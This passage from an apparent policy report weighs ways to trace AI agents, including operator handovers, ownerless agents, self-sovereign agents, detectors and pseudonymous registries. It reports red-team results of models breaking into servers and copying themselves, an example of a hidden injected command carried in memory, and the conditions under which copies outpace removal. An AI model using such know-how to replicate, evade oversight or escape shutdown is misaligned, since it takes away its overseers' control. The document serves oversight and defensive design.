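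In the second case, AI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. These agents, too, acted on someone else's system, which does not imply that they had moved to a new operator. The Australian government received a report only in September, at least two months later and perhaps nearly four. A system owner who keeps access logs for only 60 days would have deleted the relevant entries before such a report arrived, and would have to rely on the account given by the agents' operator.

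### When two operators hold the records

A change of operator makes each of these steps harder. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deployments that one organisation governs, deployments in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. The paper points out that failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls reach. Evidence can also be beyond the reach of any single organisation. A company that runs every agent can collect all the logs, but after the handover on 16 November, neither A nor B has the agent's whole history.

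Suppose that on 15 November A's instance agrees on a price with the Polish wholesaler, and on 18 November B's instance cancels the order because it considers the price too high. The agreement is in A's log and the cancellation is in B's, so the investigator needs both logs, and the memory file that A transferred, to find out whether B's instance knew about the agreement. Because one operator is in Germany and the other is in Singapore, she may also need two different legal procedures.

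Hood's scheme would not solve this problem. A change of owner requires a new Agent Genesis and a new Agent-ID, so the agent's chain would start again. If the shop owner stays the registered owner, the Agent-ID can stay the same, but B needs A's last Audit-ID to continue the chain. If A withholds it, B's first record would contain a break, which auditors would have to treat as evidence of forgery or omission even though B did nothing wrong. The parties could prevent this by including A's last Audit-ID in the lineage entry they sign at the handover. A would also have to keep its old records available, because addresses in other agents' records may still point to A.

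When operators keep logs for different periods, newer records can disappear before older ones. Suppose A deletes a customer's logs 90 days after the contract ends, while B keeps each entry for 30 days. A's October records then last until 14 February, but B's entries for 20 December, the night of the sham orders, disappear on 19 January. An investigator who receives the Portuguese supplier's complaint on 1 February can still reconstruct what the agent did in October, but B's entries for that night are gone. Chan and colleagues suggest that how long an instance's ID should stay available may depend on what the agent is used for, and note that financial institutions already have fixed periods for keeping their records. The shop owner could write one minimum period into both operators' contracts, long enough to cover late complaints.

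The operators may also disagree about who was in control. For example, an order might arrive at 12:20 on 16 November, twenty minutes after the agreed handover. A says it had stopped its instance, while B says it had not yet started its own. The signature may not settle the question if the supplier accepts an old password. The cloud companies can show which machines were running, and the model developer can show which customer's account called the model at 12:20. These records are useful because neither operator controls them. They prove less if A let B use its accounts during the transition, as companies sometimes do to avoid an interruption.

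An agent can also pick up the cause of a harmful act under one operator and carry out the act under the other. Suppose A's instance read a malicious web page on 10 November and copied a hidden command into its memory, and B's instance followed that command on 20 December. The key and the operator's log both lead to B. The hash of the memory file in the lineage entry would let an auditor confirm that the command was already in the file when A handed it over. A court would then have to decide whether B should have checked the file before starting the agent.

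## What can be done about agents that carry no identifier?

In the kettle case, the investigator could start from PA-47's key. Suppose instead that operator A secretly kept a copy of the shop's agent, removed its identifier and credentials, and used it to send the 300 sham orders through the Portuguese supplier's ordinary web form. The supplier's log would contain a network address, the order times and some invented names. Registries and delegation records would not help, because the agent presented nothing to look up.

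### Private users, hidden operators and missing owners

Many unidentified agents do no harm. A tenant in Porto might run one on her laptop to check rental listings every morning. She may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but she would probably register if a service she wanted required it and the process was cheap.

Operator A leaves out the identifier because it would have to pay for the damage if the supplier traced the agent to A. Still, A is a company with money and customers, so it responds to costs and to the risk of being caught.

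Other agents may have no active operator. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes how this could happen to an agent that holds its own cryptocurrency and rents its own computing power. If its owner dies or loses the keys, or the organisation behind it dissolves, the agent could go on earning money and paying its bills with nobody left to receive a court order. The paper, which is speculative design and reports no actual cases, calls such agents "feral", after domestic animals that have gone wild. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) imagine agents that start work only after their owner's death.

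A website can't tell from one visit which of these it is dealing with. The threat of a fine might deter operator A, but it might also scare off the tenant, and it would have no effect on an agent whose owner is dead.

### Agents that pay for themselves

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyse agents that could keep themselves running without people. They define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

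- Operational independence: it uses tools, runs programs and deals with services without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money or computing credit to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, so no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

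They expect agents to acquire these properties in stages.

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Earns at least as much as it spends | Shutting down its host or closing the account it depends on |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Starts new instances and passes on its keys and memory | Removing instances faster than new ones appear |
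| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also tests and installs changes to its own code and strategy | The same, but a countermeasure may stop working once the agent adapts |

The Tartu agent is at level 1, since the shop owner pays for everything. An agent reaches level 2 when it meets the break-even condition

E[*R*] ≥ *C*,

where E[*R*] is its expected revenue over some period and *C* is its operating cost over the same period. The cost includes use of the model, other tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts.

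Two figures that Qu and colleagues cite show how close agents might be to covering their own costs. The builder of one agent reported that it published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A model developer reports that its model can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with that income and that running cost would have $32 a week left for hosting and other expenses. But the figures come from different systems, and both are self-reported. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on freelance projects, agents completed only about 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Newer models may do better, but Qu and colleagues point out that no thorough tests measure an agent's revenue and costs together.

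Qu and colleagues also consider who would receive the money that copies earn. Each copy could keep its own income, all copies could share a wallet with the developer, or each could pay the developer part of its surplus. They expect that the first arrangements to appear will be ones that pay the developer. Those would also be the easiest to investigate, because investigators could follow the payments towards a person.

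### When copies appear faster than overseers remove them

At level 3, the agent's survival no longer depends on any one instance. Qu and colleagues express this as a persistence condition,

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

which means that new working instances appear at a higher rate than old ones disappear.

Suppose each instance starts a new one every 10 days on average, and overseers find and remove each instance after 20 days on average. The rates are 0.10 and 0.05 per instance per day, so the expected number of instances after *t* days is

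N(*t*) = N(0) × e^((0.10 − 0.05)*t*).

If overseers take an average of 20 days to remove an instance, ten instances would become about 45 after 30 days. If they cut that average to 5 days, the removal rate rises to 0.20 per day, and the expected number after 30 days falls to 0.5. Overseers can shrink the population by removing instances faster than the agent replaces them, even if they can't find every instance at once.

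Meeting the condition does not guarantee survival either. If the events are random and independent, a lineage that starts with N instances has a (0.05/0.10)ᴺ chance of eventually dying out. This is 50% for one instance but only 0.1% for ten, so an early response is worth much more than a late one.

The calculation assumes that overseers remove more instances when there are more to find. A small team might remove only three a day, however many there are. That is enough to shrink the total when the agent has 20 instances and starts two a day, but not when it has 40 and starts four. The two rates are equal at 30 instances. But if all the instances run on servers rented from one cloud company, that company might remove them all in an afternoon.

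### Spore.fun's thirteen descendants

Developers at Phala Network, a company that offers protected computing, launched an experiment called Spore.fun in December 2024. Each agent issued a cryptocurrency token, promoted it on X and used the proceeds to rent a protected area of a processor. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly changed settings. If the token didn't reach that value in time, for instance within 14 days, the agent was supposed to shut itself down.

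Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, tracked the agents using blockchain records, 17,214 posts by the original agent and two interviews with the developers. The original had two offspring, and the following generations numbered six, four and one. The average number of offspring per agent therefore rose from 2 to 3, then fell to 0.67, 0.25 and finally zero. A lineage grows only while this average is above one. By 18 May 2025, all thirteen descendants were gone and only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

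Spore.fun shows that agents can earn money, pay for hosting and start successors under real market conditions. But their income came from token speculation and depended on a wave of public interest. Automated traders bought new tokens as soon as they appeared, and the developers, not the agents, wrote the patches that countered this. The developers also had a kill switch. X limited how much each account could post and required a verified phone number for accounts that used its API. Hu and Fangting cite Spore.fun as evidence that ownerless agents are a real prospect, but Hu and Rong found several parties who could have stopped these agents.

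### Can agents copy themselves without help?

Spore.fun's agents reproduced through a routine that people had written. Other researchers have tested whether a model can work out how to copy itself.

*RepliBench*, a test suite from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses 86 tasks to test self-replication in four areas: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing them on another machine and staying there for a long time. The five models in the original 2025 test could start cloud servers and copy out weights protected by simple security, but they struggled to pass customer identity checks and to set up lasting copies.

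UK AISI's newer results, from the third quarter of 2025, show improvement, but it says this occurred only in controlled, simplified environments. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a rise in success on simplified replication tasks from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and no spontaneous attempts to replicate. RepliBench runs in an isolated environment and simulates cloud and payment companies where possible. UK AISI argues that a model that fails some parts of it probably can't replicate, but doesn't claim that a model that passes them all can. The results are also more than a year old.

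In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research instructed models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its controlling program there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered questions. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs, or 15% if refusals count as failures. These commercial models copied the weights of Qwen, a freely downloadable model, because they have no access to their own. A small version of Qwen copied itself in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, it spread from its starting machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

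The servers had a planted weakness and no defensive software, and the prompt named the target. In separate trials with a larger Qwen model, success rates at the first, second and third server were 19%, 9% and 6%. With one attempt at each, the chance of succeeding at all three would be about 0.1%, though a real agent could try again.

Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intruder. On those figures, copies would easily outpace removals. The small supply of servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable processors probably prevents this. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also argued that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network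 after every break-in would be very conspicuous.

Smaller models would make this less of an obstacle. In October 2026, Anthropic said small models might be months away from being able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. In one experiment, its researchers ran a small model across 15 TV boxes. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics replied that the experiments were simplified and ran the controlling model elsewhere. If so, the experiments did not show a complete agent copying itself from one device to another.

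Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence on autonomous replication as "Speculative" because the two studies they consider have conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication, and the review covers only models up to mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded in February that current systems could not combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world. Air and colleagues have since shown systems combining several of these abilities for a few hours against easy targets. None of these tests combined replication with earning an income, so there is still no good evidence of an agent with all four of Qu and colleagues' properties.

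### What overseers can still do

Overseers have four main tools against unidentified agents. The tools differ in what they identify and in how they affect each kind of user.

| Measure | What it identifies | Private lawful user | Operator who hides | No active operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or limiting service | Nobody | May have to register or pay in advance | Loses income or opportunities | The agent loses income |
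| Customer checks | A person or company | Gives up anonymity towards the provider | Risks being found through the account | Lead to the last known customer |
| Recognising the model | A model | Learns nothing about the user | Narrows the search | The model's developer may cut off access |
| Recognising traffic or behaviour | A kind of agent, sometimes one instance | May be flagged by mistake | Connects separate incidents | May reveal machines to switch off |

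Refusing service works even if nobody finds out who runs the agent. The Portuguese supplier could let anyone read its prices but demand an identifier or advance payment for an order. X's limit of 2,400 posts a day per account also applies regardless of who runs the account. Hu and Fangting expect control of ownerless agents to rely on measures like these, which they compare to quarantine. Websites would remove the agents from listings, and issuers of some digital currencies would freeze their funds.

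Qu and colleagues' break-even condition shows why this could work. If refusals cost the hypothetical blogging agent a fifth of the $200 it earns each week, the remaining $160 wouldn't cover even the $168 for its model. However, a service that can't tell agents from people has to make the same demand of every visitor.

### Customer checks by cloud and payment companies

In a customer check, a company verifies who is opening an account, usually with an identity document or company papers. The check identifies a person or company, who may then run a thousand agents. Banks must already do these checks. Since the end of 2024, EU rules have also required cryptocurrency companies to pass on the names of payer and payee with each transfer. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers.

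Even a small number of services that check identity can slow replication, since each new instance needs somewhere to run. The RepliBench result suggests that identity checks were a real obstacle for the models of early 2025. It would be a mistake to assume the same of 2026 models without a new test.

 

Flagging computing purchases above a set price would catch few of these agents. Air and colleagues' smaller models ran on one rented processor for $1 to $2 an hour, an ordinary purchase for a student or a small company. Qu and colleagues suggest watching instead for unusual patterns of automated purchasing, such as an account whose software keeps renting new servers. They also note that some providers of models and servers accept cryptocurrency, so an agent might not need a bank account. They think central control affects how many self-sovereign agents exist but can't rule them out.

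Identity checks also fail if the identity is false. Hu and Fangting drafted a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. They then attacked their own rules, with language models helping on both sides. In the last round, an agent met every requirement with a fabricated human owner and in effect inherited itself. Each stricter check made a convincing false identity more valuable. This was a thought experiment, but it shows why a named owner is of little use unless somebody occasionally confirms that the owner exists and responds.

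### Recognising a model or an agent

Models differ in their wording and in how they answer unusual questions. Software can learn these differences from known models and check an unknown model's answers against them. In 2024, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese tested this with a tool called LLMmap. With as few as eight questions, it identified with over 95% accuracy which of 42 model versions an application used, even when the application's instructions and settings were unknown.

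That test required a conversation with the application and a list of candidate models. The Portuguese supplier has only the completed order forms, which contain little text to compare. Even a correct result would identify only the model. This would help mainly if the developer runs the model itself and can search its records for the customer whose agent wrote the orders.

A website can learn more about a particular agent from its traffic and behaviour. It can observe how quickly a visitor moves between pages, how it fills in forms and whether its IP address belongs to a data centre. The supplier might notice that the form for each of the 300 orders was filled in at the same pace and in the same unusual sequence. This would suggest that one program sent them, but would not show who ran it. Copies of an agent may also behave alike, so a match is better evidence of a kind of agent than of an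 individual one.

Cloud companies can look for other signs of an agent. Air and colleagues explain that a self-replicating agent is detectable in principle because it transfers large files, scans networks and uses processors heavily. The larger Qwen model alone takes up about 119 gigabytes. But engineers move models between servers every day, so legitimate work can produce the same signs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which examines how public information could reveal AI systems outside human control, adds that an agent may leave obvious traces early on and fewer as it becomes more capable.

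### How many innocent users would a detector flag?

Suppose an online marketplace receives a million visits a day, of which 1,000 come from harmful unidentified agents. Its detector recognises 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of all other visits. It then flags 950 harmful visits and 9,990 innocent ones. The probability that a flagged visit is harmful is

950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%.

Although the detector is right about 99% of the time, it flags more than ten innocent visits for each harmful one because harmful visits are so rare. If the marketplace blocked every flagged visit, nearly all the people and agents it turned away would have done nothing wrong. A person who visits daily, with an independent 1% risk of being flagged each time, would have a 97% chance of being flagged at least once in a year.

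For 95% of flagged visits to be harmful, the detector could wrongly flag only about 50 of the 999,000 innocent visits, or 0.005%. A second detector with the same error rates would raise that share from 8.7% to 90% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but they probably would not be. Someone who uses a screen reader or a privacy tool may look unusual to both detectors and be flagged repeatedly.

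The right response depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Asking a flagged visitor to confirm an email address is a small burden, so a marketplace could reasonably do it on weak evidence. Closing an account or reporting its owner to the police needs additional evidence.

### Do identifier rules burden only the compliant?

Critics of identifier rules can point out that the tenant in Porto would register while operator A would not. The rules would take up honest people's time and reduce their privacy without affecting the dangerous agents. Qu and colleagues similarly expect regulation in general to reduce compliant deployments of self-sovereign agents without eliminating anonymous ones, because people who act out of ideology or malice may not fear legal liability, and an agent may keep running after its owner is no longer involved.

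Supporters can reply that an agent that trades needs suppliers, payment services and hosting, so requiring an identifier for access to these gives even a reluctant operator a reason to get one. Spore.fun supports this reply, since agents that were meant to be independent still needed X to reach buyers. An operator with an identifier can still misbehave, but it then risks losing its account and reputation.

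Refusing service and checking customers do much less to deter agents that steal what they need. An agent that breaks into a server pays nothing for hosting and never meets a customer check. Only better security and quick removal would help against it. Closing off lawful income may also make agents more likely to turn to illegal work. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its revenue may discover that such work pays better.

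Qu and colleagues suggest that when an agent has no operator, courts could act on its assets, for example by freezing its funds, while people who helped deploy it or profit from it stay liable. A court could then act even when there is nobody to summon, provided that some company can freeze the money.

The objection is therefore strong against requiring every agent to carry an identifier everywhere, but much weaker against requiring one only for services where an anonymous agent can do expensive damage. The tenant could go on reading rental listings without registering. The Portuguese supplier could demand either an identifier or full payment before it packs an order. At €200 an order, operator A would then have to pay €60,000 to send its 300 sham orders without an identifier.

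## What does traceability cost in privacy and security?

An identifier that lets an investigator find operator A also makes it possible to link records about people who have done nothing wrong. If the shop owner in Tartu uses PA-47 with every supplier, bank and freight company, anyone who obtains records from several of them can match the entries and learn things about her business that no single company knew.

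### What counterparties can learn together

Suppose that in one week PA-47 asks the Polish wholesaler for sixty days to pay, a shopfitter in Riga for a quote, and an insurer for the price of covering a second shop. Each request is ordinary, but together they suggest that the owner is opening a branch in Riga and is short of cash. The wholesaler might refuse credit as a result.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) uses "partial identity" for the facts about an agent in one domain, such as finance or supply chains, and "total identity" for the union of them all:

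total identity = ⋃ (*d*, partial identity in *d*), over every domain *d* in which the agent takes part.

The paper defines the union so people can reason about an agent across all its work. A data broker would want the same union, and a lasting identifier makes it easy to compute because the same string appears in every record.

Flanagan argues that an agent's requests can reveal more than ordinary browsing does. Visits to several airline websites show only that somebody looked for a flight. An agent's instructions might also show that the traveller has a medical condition, a price limit and a job interview she is hiding from her employer, which is more than anyone in the transaction needs to know. Flanagan worries that services could connect a person's activities across contexts, either through identifiers or through the information they exchange to establish trust in the agent.

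Chan and colleagues compare the tracking risk of agent IDs to that of cookies, which let companies follow a browser from site to site. Even if an ID contains no history, outsiders can build one by recording each time they encounter it. Anyone who learns a long-running agent's habits this way can then try to influence it. For instance, an advertiser could try to make it recommend certain products, and a political campaign could use it to sway its user's vote.

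Chan and colleagues also fear that services would rank users. For example, if new shops appear often in fraud statistics because criminals pose as them, a service that refuses agents from new shops would punish honest owners for other people's crimes. They point to a similar problem in toxic-language detectors, which can be biased against African American English. They add that a refusal can be unjust even when the trait does cause harm. Users may be unable to avoid these problems by going without an ID, since agents with IDs may prefer to deal with each other.

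### What a log of moves reveals

An overseer who tracks an agent's hosts may also be tracking a person. If the tenant in Porto runs her agent on a laptop, a log of its network addresses could show her home connection, a hotel in Madrid and a hospital's guest network. Removing her name would do little to hide her identity. In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

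For the Tartu shop, the log shows when the owner left operator A, and the extra copy in December suggests how busy she expects to be. The lineage and delegation records may also name her freight company. A competitor could learn a lot from these records without seeing her orders.

EU data protection law covers such a log if its holder has reasonable means of finding out whom it concerns, even if the log uses a pseudonym instead of a name. The law generally doesn't protect companies as such, so a sole trader has more protection than a company that uses the same agent.

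A registry exposes less if it records only the operator and the country, while operator B keeps the detailed list of hosts. B could delete old entries after a fixed period, but if that period is short, this also destroys evidence, such as B's entries for the night of the sham orders.

### The proposal by Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu

At a workshop in August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies looked for a way to make agents traceable without naming their principals in every transaction. Hadfield and colleagues describe the resulting design, which has five parts:

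1. **Registration.** The agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to a legally responsible person or company.
2. **Pairwise pseudonyms.** The agent receives identifiers that do not reveal its principal. Each counterparty gets a different one.
3. **Agent profile.** The registry holds further information that a counterparty may need. It should normally include a "bill of materials" (the models, their test results and the agent's provider), the principal's identity, and the scope and source of the agent's authority. Other fields could describe what the agent is trying to achieve.
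4. **Tiered checks.** A counterparty may ignore identity, confirm only that the pseudonym exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile.
5. **Escrow.** A neutral third party stores the sensitive data, including the links between pseudonyms and principals. It discloses all or part of the data only through due process of law, if the agent's actions caused harm.

Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start without a new law or government body, because existing and proposed standards already support these functions.

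When the purchasing agent asks the Portuguese supplier for a price, the supplier might not check anything. Before accepting a small order, it might confirm that the agent's pseudonym exists. Before a large one, it might ask for the agent's spending limit and who granted it. After the 300 sham orders, it could ask a court to order the escrow holder to disclose the owner's name.

The profile is a weak point in the design because one of its standard fields is the principal's identity. A powerful supplier could refuse to trade unless the agent reveals that field, and the pseudonym would then no longer hide the principal from that supplier. A field for the agent's aims could expose what worries Flanagan. The proposal also compares the pseudonym to a licence plate that counterparties can trace "by sending requests to the registry", but the escrow releases data only by due process, so somebody would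 have to decide which requests the registry may answer without a court.

### How to compute a pairwise pseudonym

Pairwise pseudonyms already exist for people. OpenID Connect is a standard that lets someone log in to one service with an account from another, called the provider. Under the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, a provider can give every service the same "public" identifier for a user or give each service a different, "pairwise" one. The standard's first example of a pairwise method is

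sub = SHA-256(sector_identifier || local_account_id || salt),

where "sub" is the pseudonym, || means joining the strings together, and the salt is a secret value that only the provider knows. The sector identifier usually comes from the service's domain name. For agents, the registry could take the provider's place and use PA-47 as the account:

| Service | Text that the registry hashes | Pseudonym (invented and shortened) |
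|---|---|---|
| Polish wholesaler | wholesaler.example + PA-47 + salt | 7c1e… |
| Portuguese supplier | supplier.example + PA-47 + salt | b904… |
| Freight company | freight.example + PA-47 + salt | 2fd8… |

The wholesaler always sees 7c1e, so it can recognise a returning customer, but it cannot match that customer with b904 at the Portuguese supplier. Without the salt, the wholesaler could hash every number from PA-1 to PA-99999 together with the supplier's domain name and look for b904 in the results. The hashing takes a laptop less than a second.

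The provider can also encrypt the same information, or generate a random string for each pair of account and service and store it in a table. The method matters less than ensuring that only the provider can reverse the pseudonym. Dzhuvinov reported in *Core 8.1*, an issue filed with the OpenID Foundation, that developers were copying the example formulas literally, and suggested pointing them to established methods such as HMAC, a standard way to compute a hash with a secret key.

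A wrong sector setting can also remove the protection. The standard lets several websites under common control share a sector identifier, so that a company can recognize the same customer on two domains, or still recognize its customers after it changes domain. The software vendor Curity's documentation page *Pairwise Subject Identifiers* warns that if services registered from one template all get the same sector identifier, the pairwise pseudonym becomes an ordinary one. Similarly, if an online marketplace registered as a single sector, all its sellers would see the same pseudonym for the Tartu agent.

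The agent must also use a separate key and credential for each pseudonym. If it signs with one key everywhere, suppliers can link its pseudonyms by matching the public keys.

### Three complaints about one agent

Suppose the purchasing agent deals with only these three companies, and each has one complaint in December. The wholesaler reports a late cancellation, the Portuguese supplier reports a false delivery address, and the freight company reports a lorry that nobody loaded. Each company sees only its own complaint, under a pseudonym the others don't recognize. Only the registry can link 7c1e, b904 and 2fd8 to PA-47.

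The difference is considerable. Assume that 1% of agents are faulty, that a faulty agent causes a complaint at any given company with probability 0.5, and that a sound one does so with probability 0.05, independently at each company. After one complaint, the probability that the agent is faulty is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9%.

After complaints from all three, it is

(0.01 × 0.5³) / (0.01 × 0.5³ + 0.99 × 0.05³) ≈ 91%.

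None of the three companies has good reason to refuse the agent, but the registry has good reason to contact its operator.

To do this, the registry must know which pseudonyms belong together and which of them have drawn a complaint. It doesn't need the owner's name, the goods or the price. But it used these companies' domain names to compute the pseudonyms, so it learns that PA-47 deals with them. The registry therefore collects the owner's supplier list, which the pseudonyms hide from her suppliers. If suppliers also ask the registry to confirm the pseudonym before each order, it learns when and how often the shop buys.

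The registry can avoid keeping a record of each order by signing a credential in advance. Suppliers can then check the signature themselves and download a list of cancelled pseudonyms once an hour, without revealing individual orders to the registry. However, a supplier may accept a credential for up to an hour after it is cancelled.

### Can the registry know less?

Selective disclosure lets an agent prove one claim without showing the rest of its credential. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, the agent could prove that an order is within its limit without revealing the limit. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* suggests selective disclosure for audits and for delegating contracts, where some of the information may be unnecessary or even dangerous to reveal. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent's instructions,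 which may contain both private details and hidden commands that a counterparty would want to know about. They also warn that once a company has a user's identity, it can pass it on. Selective disclosure limits what suppliers learn, but the registry still holds the full profile.

Unlinkable credentials go further. Each time, the agent presents a fresh proof that it holds a valid credential, and not even the issuer can tell that two proofs came from the same agent. With some versions, called delegatable anonymous credentials, PA-47 could derive a narrower credential for the freight agent, which could prove its authority without revealing who granted it. *PCC* (2026) points out that in early schemes the proof grows with the number of delegations. The size and shape of the underlying material also reveal the length of the delegation chain to the holder, or to any company that computes the proof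 for it, even if the final recipient learns nothing. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) considers such techniques a way to reconcile audits with privacy, but calls fitting them into existing standards and regulations a significant challenge.

If nobody can link the agent's proofs, the faulty agent behind the three complaints would look like three agents with one mishap each. A scheme could let an authority link proofs after a complaint, but that authority would then have much the same power as the registry.

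Split custody keeps the link but divides the knowledge needed to follow it. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system that works this way. They helped to build it and work for organisations involved in it, and their paper, written before the launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, reports no measurements. For an individual, the system works as follows:

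1. The Ministry of Public Security checks the person's identity, including her face, and gives the State Information Center (SIC), another government body, a reference number instead of her name.
2. SIC links that number to the public key of each agent she registers, and issues a credential stating that the agent belongs to a verified principal.
3. Services check the credential and keep a record of each verified call. They never see the name or the reference number.
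4. To trace an agent, a legal authority first compels SIC to hand over the reference number, then compels the ministry to say whose number it is.

A thief or a dishonest official at either agency gets only half of the link. The state can compel both agencies, however, and no technical barrier stops an improper request. He and colleagues acknowledge this and concede that a cryptographic threshold scheme, in which a set number of key holders (say three out of five) must cooperate to run a trace, would resist abuse better. But key holders may be unavailable when a legitimate request arrives, and He and colleagues expect that the state would appoint the key holders anyway.

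The split also makes abuse harder to audit. Each agency may log its own step, but no one can combine the two logs without gaining the ability to identify people. Because one person's agents all share her reference number, SIC can build a profile of everything registered to her, even without knowing her name. A separate number for each agent would prevent this but would make it harder to cancel all her agents at once.

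Suppliers in the Chinese system all see the same public identifier for an agent. They could combine their records into a history of the agent, though not into the principal's name. The designs therefore protect against different people:

| Design | Suppliers who pool their records | What the record keeper learns | Who can connect the three complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One public identifier | Can build the agent's history | Whatever the register requires | Anyone with the records |
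| Pairwise pseudonyms, one registry | Cannot match the identifiers | The principal, her agents and their counterparties | The registry |
| Split custody as in China | Can build the agent's history without the name | Each agency has half of the link | The suppliers |
| Unlinkable credentials | Cannot match the proofs | That it issued a credential | Nobody |

A registry could combine pairwise pseudonyms (a different one for each counterparty) with split custody. One organisation would link the pseudonyms to a random number and count complaints, and another would hold the name behind that number and disclose it only if a court asked. The first organisation would still know which suppliers an unnamed shop uses, which may be enough to identify a small shop.

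### Do pseudonyms survive a change of operator?

If operator A computes the pseudonyms with its own salt, B would compute different ones after the handover. The suppliers would then see a new customer, and the wholesaler's October complaint would stay attached to an unused pseudonym. A could give B the salt, but A may also use it to protect other customers. If a third-party registry holds the salt and the account, neither has to move, and the wholesaler still sees the pseudonym 7c1e, now linked to B's key.

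The handover can still link the pseudonyms. At noon on 16 November, 7c1e, b904 and 2fd8 all get new keys, and their requests start arriving from Singapore instead of Frankfurt. Suppliers who compare logs will notice that the three changed together.

How much this reveals depends on how many other agents change operator at the same time. In a registry of 10,000 agents that each change operator every 30 days on average, about 333 change per day, or 0.23 per minute. If the changes are random, there is a 79% chance (e^−0.23) that no other agent changed in the same minute as PA-47. Two suppliers who each saw a change at 12:00 can therefore be fairly confident that it was the same agent. If they knew only the date, the agent would be one of over 300. But if they also knew the operators' names, they could still identify it, because perhaps only one agent moved from A to B that day.

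The registry could update each supplier at a different random time, but A's key would then keep working at some suppliers for hours after the handover. A safer design would give every agent new keys at midnight, whether or not it has changed operator, and schedule handovers for that moment, so that a new key would not reveal a handover. The registry would also have to hide the operator's name from suppliers and confirm only that a reachable operator exists. B would have to route its requests so that they did not suddenly come from another country.

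Behaviour can also link pseudonyms. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a framework that records how an agent sets up its secure connection, which headers it sends and how it acts on the page. The researchers ran each agent 30 times on the same task to find consistent behaviour. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a classifier tried to identify 14 browser agents from their behaviour. Its F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.90 for UITars-7B, a much weaker agent. A match identifies only a type of agent, but a rare type combined with a simultaneous change of address may leave only one candidate. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper on the connection, without visiting any supplier, could work out which agents a person uses and infer sensitive facts from that use over time.

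The Tartu shop has a simpler problem. Every supplier that delivers kettles needs its address, and every supplier that receives a payment may see the account name. Similarly, as He and colleagues point out, an agent that books one household's appointments reveals its principal through the content of its requests. The pseudonyms protect the shop's owner while she compares prices, but not much after she has ordered. They suit the tenant in Porto better, since she can read listings for months before she tells a landlord who she is.

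### What an attacker could do with the system

A registry collects valuable information in one place. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal the database that links IDs to user accounts, and that a government could force the database's owner to reveal who uses a particular system. With the OpenID formula, a thief who obtains the salt and the list of accounts can also work out old pseudonyms. For 100,000 agents and 1,000 services, this takes 100 million hashes, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes. The registry can replace the salt, but that breaks the link to earlier complaints and doesn't protect records the thief has already matched. Split custody helps because the thief would have to break into two organisations to get the names.

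Public registry entries can expose an agent to attack. SAGA's central provider records the host's network address, and if a public registry listed it, an attacker would know which machine to overload or break into. Listing the model is a smaller risk. *A Whole New World* (2025) notes that an attacker who works out which model an agent uses can tailor attacks to that model's known weaknesses, and a public entry would save the attacker the work. Suppliers rarely need either field, so the registry could publish a contact for stopping the agent and show the host and model only to auditors.

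Whoever can revoke an agent's credentials can also stop an honest business. In the Chinese system, cancelling a person's reference number cuts off each of their agents the next time a service verifies one of its calls, which He and colleagues call a pseudonymous kill switch. SIC may use it only when an authorised agency formally requests it, but is technically able to act alone. He and colleagues have not settled which agencies may ask, whether existing credentials also lapse, or how a person could appeal.

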